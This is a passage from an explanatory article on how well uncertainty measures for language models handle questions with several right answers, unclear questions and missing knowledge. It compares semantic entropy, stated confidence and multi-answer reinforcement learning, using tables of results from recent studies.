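| Small network reading the model's internal state | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The drop is large, but the test is stricter than many users need because it measures how closely a model's answers match the relative frequencies of the right answers in Wikipedia. A model that always answers "heat" is always right, yet its divergence from those frequencies is high.

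### When any right answer will do

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, counted any valid answer as correct. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions and had people check them. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one asks for any of several (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one leaves out information the model would need, so the only correct response is to ask for clarification.

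They measured how much the quality of the remaining answers improves when a system rejects the most uncertain ones. A score of 0 is no better than rejecting at random, and 1 is perfect. These are averages over five models:

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Probability of the answer given | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
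| Confidence the model states | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Semantic entropy was still clearly useful when questions had several right answers. These results most likely differ from Tomov and colleagues' because the studies count different things as errors. The probability of a single answer did almost as well as semantic entropy, so a tester who can read token probabilities may gain little from repeated sampling.

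Entropy can overstate uncertainty when a question has several right answers and understate it when a question is unclear. If a model gives $N$ right answers equally often, its entropy is $\ln N$, which rises with the number of right answers it can give. When a question was unclear, models almost never asked for clarification. They usually picked one interpretation and answered it consistently, so the entropy was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. *MAQA* (2024) had already found that error detection suffered more from clear questions with several answers than from ambiguous ones.

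### Attempts to separate the sources

Since the output distribution isn't enough, proposed methods use additional information. One compares several models, as in the table above. It fails if one model always answers "heat", another "fuel" and a third "oxygen", because the models disagree as much as possible even though their combined answers match the right answers almost exactly. Another method, iterative prompting, tests whether misleading information in the prompt changes a model's answers. Tomov and colleagues found that it was no better than semantic entropy on AmbigQA and at most slightly better on MAQA.

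*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures the spread over possible interpretations of the question instead of the spread over answers. For "Who won the championship in 2024?", the interpretations would be different sports and competitions. This can show that a system should ask for clarification, and it avoids confusing an unclear question with a model's ignorance. The method doesn't address clear questions with several right answers, such as one about the fire triangle.

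In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025), a second model reads the conflicting answers and labels their cause as either an unclear question or a gap in the first model's knowledge. Clarifying the question greatly reduced uncertainty in the cases labeled unclear and had little effect in the others. This is a good check on the labels because clarification should help mainly when the question was unclear. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that information about ambiguity helps to predict errors from uncertainty, but its method needs training questions that people have labeled as ambiguous or clear.

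*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) estimates the two kinds of uncertainty separately from a model's gradients, which measure how sensitive its output is to changes in its weights. When used to detect wrong answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the two estimates scored 0.60 and 0.55 individually and 0.63 combined. This modest gain doesn't show that each estimate measures the kind of uncertainty it is named after.

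Data with more than one recorded answer per question could help more. Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of "yes" for a group of questions. Either the answer to each question is random, or half the questions always have the answer "yes" and half always "no", and the model's predictions don't distinguish them. With one recorded answer per question, the data look the same in both cases. With two independent answers, the pairs agree half the time in the first case and always in the second. Dai and colleagues discuss methods that use repeated answers, and Tomov and colleagues recommend training models to represent the two kinds of uncertainty instead of trying to extract them afterwards.

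### Training a model to give several answers

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained a model to write several possible answers in one response, each with a confidence. Ordinary reinforcement learning with checkable answers rewards one correct answer, so a model learns to repeat its best guess. Their version asks for $K$ different answers $a_i$ with confidences $q_i$ and uses the reward

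$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{K} c_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (q_i - c_i)^2$$

where $c_i$ is 1 if answer $a_i$ is correct and 0 otherwise. The first part rewards every correct answer, and the second is a Brier score. Suppose a model lists tuberculosis with a confidence of 0.4, pneumonia with 0.3 and bronchitis with 0.3, and the first two are on the reference list. The reward is 2 − 0.31, or 1.69. With confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2 it would have been 1.97. Over many cases, the model gets the highest reward by stating how often each kind of answer is really correct. A response that repeats an answer gets no reward.

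Puri and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with $K=3$ on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the model reads a patient's symptoms and lists plausible diagnoses, several of which can be correct. In a modified version of HotPotQA, each question has one right answer, but one or both of the paragraphs needed to find it are missing. In MBPP, the model writes short programs. The table compares three separate responses from a model trained to give one answer with a single response from a model trained to give three. Both models had the confidence term in their reward.

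| Task | Training | Coverage | First answer correct | Tokens for three answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
| DDXPlus | Three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| HotPotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| HotPotQA | Three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| MBPP | One answer | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| MBPP | Three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

Coverage here is the number of correct answers among the three. The paper defines it as a share, but the value of 1.38 for MBPP can only be a count. Comparisons within a task are valid either way.

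The new training raised coverage on every task. On DDXPlus it also made the first diagnosis less accurate, so ordinary training is better for a user who reads only the first answer. Much of the reduction in tokens comes from asking for a list. When Puri and colleagues asked the single-answer model for three diagnoses in one response, it used 703 tokens instead of 1,378, but coverage fell to 0.49. On coding, the new training reduced the number of tokens, but asking for a list did not.

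The variety in the programs is partly superficial. Puri and colleagues count two programs as different if their syntax trees differ. In one of their examples, two of the three programs convert both numbers to text and compare the lengths, and the only real difference is that one stores the text in variables first. The gain is more convincing on DDXPlus, where the answers are names of diseases. In 30 answers to the same case, a model trained to give several answers without stating confidences named about eight different diagnoses, compared with four for the model trained to give a single answer.

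The effect on calibration varied by task. These are the expected calibration errors for the first answer:

| Training | DDXPlus | HotPotQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no confidence term | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| One answer, with confidence term | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| Three answers, no confidence term | 0.16 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Three answers, with confidence term | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

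On HotPotQA, the model trained to give three answers was much worse calibrated than the one trained to give one. Its three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The reward doesn't require a total of 100%, and when a question has one right answer, the rules only forbid a higher total. But the model didn't learn to leave some probability for answers it hadn't listed.

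### A list, a question or no answer

The right response to uncertainty depends on its source. Goloburda and colleagues recommend that a system abstain or look up the facts when it lacks knowledge, ask for clarification when the question is unclear, and answer when there are several right answers. For example, if a user asks for one desert animal, the system can name one without listing the alternatives and their probabilities.

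A list of possible answers is most useful when the user can narrow it down. In an example from Puri and colleagues, a patient has a fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, which could mean appendicitis or a kidney stone. A doctor who knows both possibilities can order a blood count and a urine test. The doctor would miss useful information if the model refused to answer or gave only one diagnosis.

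Whether a system should give a single answer or abstain depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the harm is three times the good, answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. A diagnosis with 40% confidence falls below that threshold but can still belong on a list of possible diagnoses. The list should also give the probability that none of its entries is right. For the HotPotQA questions with missing paragraphs, that probability is more than 70%, so the system should say it lacks the information, or look for it, before offering three guesses.

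### Stated confidence and sampled spread

Asking a model how confident it is takes much less computation than drawing fifty answers. In Goloburda and colleagues' test on questions with one right answer, stated confidence scored 0.855 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.427 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.437 for Gemma 3 12B. On questions with several right answers, it remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but failed badly for Llama 3.3 70B. A good average across models can therefore hide the fact that stated confidence is nearly useless for one of them.

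A model may contain information about the spread of its own answers that its output doesn't normally include. Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from the question alone, how the model's answers would be distributed. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution more accurately were also better calibrated. The experiment required extra training, so it doesn't show that simply asking a model for its confidence would retrieve the same information.

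Dai and colleagues tested models' stated probabilities against exact ones. They simulated cases such as loans, wrote each one up as a memo that left out some of the facts, and calculated the true probability of the outcome given the facts in the memo, such as a 12.3% chance that one company would default. Given 25 example memos with known outcomes, GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the true probabilities for decisions on submitted papers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest for loans and for audits of possible information leaks. These are probabilities of events in the world, and a model could estimate them well without being able to predict its own answers.

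To compare stated and sampled probabilities, a tester could ask the model for a list of answers with probabilities, draw fifty separate answers to the same question, and calculate the total variation distance between the two distributions. A small distance would show only that the model is consistent. If it names Sydney as Australia's capital every time and states a confidence of 100%, the distance is zero but the answer is wrong. When the two distributions differ, the stated probabilities may be the better guide. For example, a post-trained model might give the same answer in 95 of 100 calls but state a confidence of 70%. If such answers are right 70% of the time, the stated figure is the better estimate of the model's accuracy.
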